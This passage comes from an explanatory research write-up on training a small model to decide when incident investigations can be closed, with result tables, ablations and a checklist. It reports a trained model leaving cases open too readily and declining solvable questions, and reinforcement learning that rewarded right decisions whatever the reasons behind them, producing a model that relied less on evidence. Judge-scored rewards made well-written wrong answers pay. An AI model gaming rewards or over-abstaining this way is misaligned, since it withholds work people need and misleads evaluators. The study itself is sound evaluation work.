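How testers make evidence insufficient also matters. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) trained a model to say whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. When every training example of insufficient evidence used a blank placeholder, the model recognised new placeholders perfectly. But it recognised none of 54 cases in which the evidence was relevant but incomplete. Nautil removes items without leaving a placeholder, which avoids this particular clue.

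The removal test has a different weakness because the remaining evidence may still be enough. The researchers flagged removed items whose content might appear elsewhere in the file. Only ten of the 23 cases with official reports in this test had no flagged items.

### How the untrained models did

The table shows the decisions of three models without Nautil training, followed by two trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B. Nautil-SFT had supervised fine-tuning, and Nautil-RLVR had supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

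| Model | Closed when it should | Left open when it should | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy within sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81% | 19% | 49.9 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 59% | 79.3 | 77.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78% | 85% | 81.8 | 73.0 |
| Nautil-SFT | 45% | 94% | 69.2 | 60.4 |
| Nautil-RLVR | 81% | 85% | 83.3 | 74.1 |
| Program that reads only the source | 78% | 88% | 83.0 | 50.0 |

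Gemini closed every case that it should have closed, but it also closed 17 of the 41 that should have stayed open. In the removal test, it rarely responded to the loss of the grounds:

| Model | Closed the control version | Closed with grounds removed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93% | 87% | −6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 93% | −7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83% | 35% | −48 |
| Nautil-SFT | 52% | 26% | −26 |
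| Nautil-RLVR | 77% | 61% | −16 |

Some of Gemini's closures may come from memory, because the aircraft case still contains enough detail to match it to a public report. Running the models on the brief alone would help check this.

The paper argues that knowing when to close a case does not come with greater capability. GPT-6 Sol is a counterexample, because it did well on both measures without training on Nautil. The removal test favours GPT-6 Sol because the researchers removed the items it had cited, but the model also left 85% of the undetermined cases open. A developer with access to a model like this may not need to train one to know when to close a case.

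A third test examines the answer itself. GPT-6 Sol compared each answer with the official finding and judged whether the cause was right, whether the answer presented a mere suggestion as established fact, and whether the cited evidence supported its claims:

| Model | Named the right cause | Overstated the evidence | Right cause without overstating | Causal claims with supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
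| Qwen3.5-9B | 54% | 97% | 3% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84% | 91% | 9% | 56% |
| Nautil-SFT | 56% | 35% | 43% | 78% |
| Nautil-RLVR | 62% | 38% | 36% | 76% |

Gemini was much better at finding causes than at stating how well the evidence supported them, but the size of that gap depends on the judge. GPT-6 Sol rated Gemini's answers as overstated in all 17 cases that Gemini wrongly closed, including the aircraft case, where Gemini had described part of the explanation as unknown. Claude Sonnet 5, judging the same set of answers, rated 55% of Gemini's and 11% of Nautil-SFT's as overstated.

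On a separate sample of 50 answers, the two judges agreed about overstatement only half the time, barely better than chance (kappa 0.15). A third judge, Grok 4.7, agreed with GPT-6 Sol on 86% of the answers. All three found much less overstatement in the trained models than in the untrained models, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the percentages.

### Teaching by example

To create the training examples, the researchers gave GPT-6 Sol each file with the official analysis and the right decision, and had it plan an investigation that would lead to that decision. A program turned the plan into a conversation containing the actual evidence, and rejected any plan that cited an item before requesting it. GPT-6 Sol then scored the results, and the researchers kept only those with high scores, which left 518 of the first 1,345 candidates. They later added more examples and fine-tuned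 Qwen3.5-9B on a total of 545.

In these investigations, GPT-6 Sol retraced an argument whose conclusion it already had. Such examples can teach a model to connect evidence to a conclusion, but are less likely to teach it to recover after following a wrong lead.

Fine-tuning mainly changed how cautious the model was. It named the right cause about as often as before, but overstated the evidence in 35% of its answers, down from 97%. Part of that drop comes from the roughly 27% of Nautil-SFT's answers that made no causal claim. If none of those counted as overstated, the model still overstated the evidence in nearly half of the rest.

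When the researchers left out the training examples that ended with an open case, the model never left a case open and overstated the evidence in 84% of its answers. CaRT's training pairs likewise included both decisions.

The examples also contained a ledger in which the model marked each hypothesis as open, favoured or weakened, citing evidence for every change. Training without the ledger gave a balanced accuracy of 76.3, slightly higher than Nautil-SFT's, though the difference could be chance. A tester who looked only at accuracy would therefore have discarded the ledger. But removing a conclusion's grounds lowered the closure rate by only 9 points in the model trained without it, compared with 26 for Nautil-SFT.

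Asking the untrained model to keep a ledger was not a substitute for training. Its balanced accuracy rose only to 55.3, and it still overstated the evidence in 95% of its answers. Abstain-R1, a smaller model that other researchers had trained to decline single questions, scored 27.9, largely because 44% of its investigations ended without a decision.

Nautil-SFT also became too likely to leave cases open, and closed only 45% of those it should have. In one case that it wrongly left open, an engine failed after the pilot switched to the left fuel tank. A test showed that fuel could reach the engine from that tank only when an added valve was off, and investigators had found the valve on. Nautil-SFT misread the test and did not rule out water in the fuel, even though its answer included the fact that the pilot had found none before the flight. Gemini read the test correctly and closed the case.

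When Nautil-SFT left a case open, it named specific missing evidence only 32% of the time, compared with 100% for Gemini. "The cause is unresolved" doesn't much help an investigator who has to decide which record to look for next, so a developer would need to raise that rate before relying on the model's open cases.

### Rewarding the decision

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to correct the model's reluctance. Each attempt earned 1 point if the decision to close or leave open was right and lost 1 point if it was wrong or missing. A program also deducted points for faults such as citing unread evidence or taking more than six turns. The program compared these deductions only among attempts with the same decision, so they didn't favour either decision. Training drew equally from every combination of source and decision, so the model couldn't earn more points by recognising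 the source.

Balanced accuracy rose from 69.2 to 83.3, and accuracy within sources rose from 60.4 to 74.1. The model now closed 81% of the cases it should have closed and still left open 85% of those that should stay open.

Its decisions also seemed to depend less on the evidence. Removing the grounds lowered its closure rate by 16 points, compared with 26 before reinforcement learning. With only 23 cases, this difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the change in the effect runs from 29 points weaker to 10 points stronger. On the 20 cases without flagged repeats, which include server incidents, the effect fell from 23 points to 5. The model also addressed the main competing explanation in 17% of its answers, down from 38%.

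The reward makes such a change plausible, because the model is rewarded for a right decision whatever the reasons behind it. Performance on the 20 largest files, 18 of which should be closed, also suggests such a change. When Nautil-RLVR chose what to read, it closed 93% of the cases it should have closed, but only 8 of its 60 answers fully matched the main cause. When it was given the whole file at once, it closed 61% of those cases, and 16 of 56 judged answers fully matched. The two set-ups also had different prompts and length limits, so the comparison is only suggestive.

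As a remedy, the researchers tried adding a judge's score for the quality of the conclusion to the reward on every attempt, but after ten training steps the model closed only 17% of the cases it should have. They suggest that the problem arises when the model makes the wrong decision on every attempt at a case. With a reward for the decision alone, the model learns little from such a group. If a judge also scores the attempts, the best-written wrong answer earns an above-average reward, and the model becomes more likely to repeat it.

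The judge rated this nearly useless model's conclusions the best in the study, and the model overstated the evidence in only 19% of its answers. If the researchers had measured only quality, they would have picked this model. Adding the judge's score only when the decision was right prevented the collapse, but raised balanced accuracy to just 73.0.

Penalties for wrong answers can also push a model towards never answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model may then decline even questions it can still solve.

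### How far the results carry over

The results for Nautil-RLVR may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used a set of cases that included 22 of the 64 test cases to choose among versions of the model saved during training. The chosen version scored 86.4 on the other 42, but the program that reads only the source scored 98.3 on them, so we can't tell from those cases whether the model was reading the evidence.

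The researchers also tested 141 cases from outside the training domains: highway and pipeline accidents, medical diagnoses, software faults, and a simulated chemical plant. Balanced accuracy was 50.6 for the untrained Qwen3.5-9B, 61.7 for Nautil-SFT, and 67.0 for Nautil-RLVR. But the right decision again correlated with the domain, and within individual domains no model was clearly better than chance.

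In other fields, the training seems mostly to have made the models reluctant to close investigations. All 18 software faults should have been closed. The untrained model closed 94% of them, Nautil-SFT closed none, and Nautil-RLVR closed 7%. Nautil-SFT left open 92% of the medical cases that should have stayed open, but closed only a quarter of those that should have been closed. A developer who wants a model to investigate a new kind of incident will therefore probably need training examples from that field, including some cases that should be closed and some that should stay open.

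### A checklist for a similar study

1. Define what counts as an established cause, and how far back the explanation must go.
2. Score a program that sees only the source, wording or length of each case. If it does well, report accuracy within groups where that clue is useless.
3. Report wrongly closed cases and wrongly open cases separately.
4. Remove the grounds for each conclusion, compare the result with a control that loses the same amount of other evidence, and check whether the remaining evidence is still enough.
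5. Judge what the model claims and what it says is missing, using at least one judge that didn't write the training examples.
6. Include open cases in training, and don't let a well-written answer earn credit for a wrong decision.
7. Repeat every test after each stage of training, with enough cases to detect a loss of evidence dependence, and include cases from fields that the model hasn't seen.
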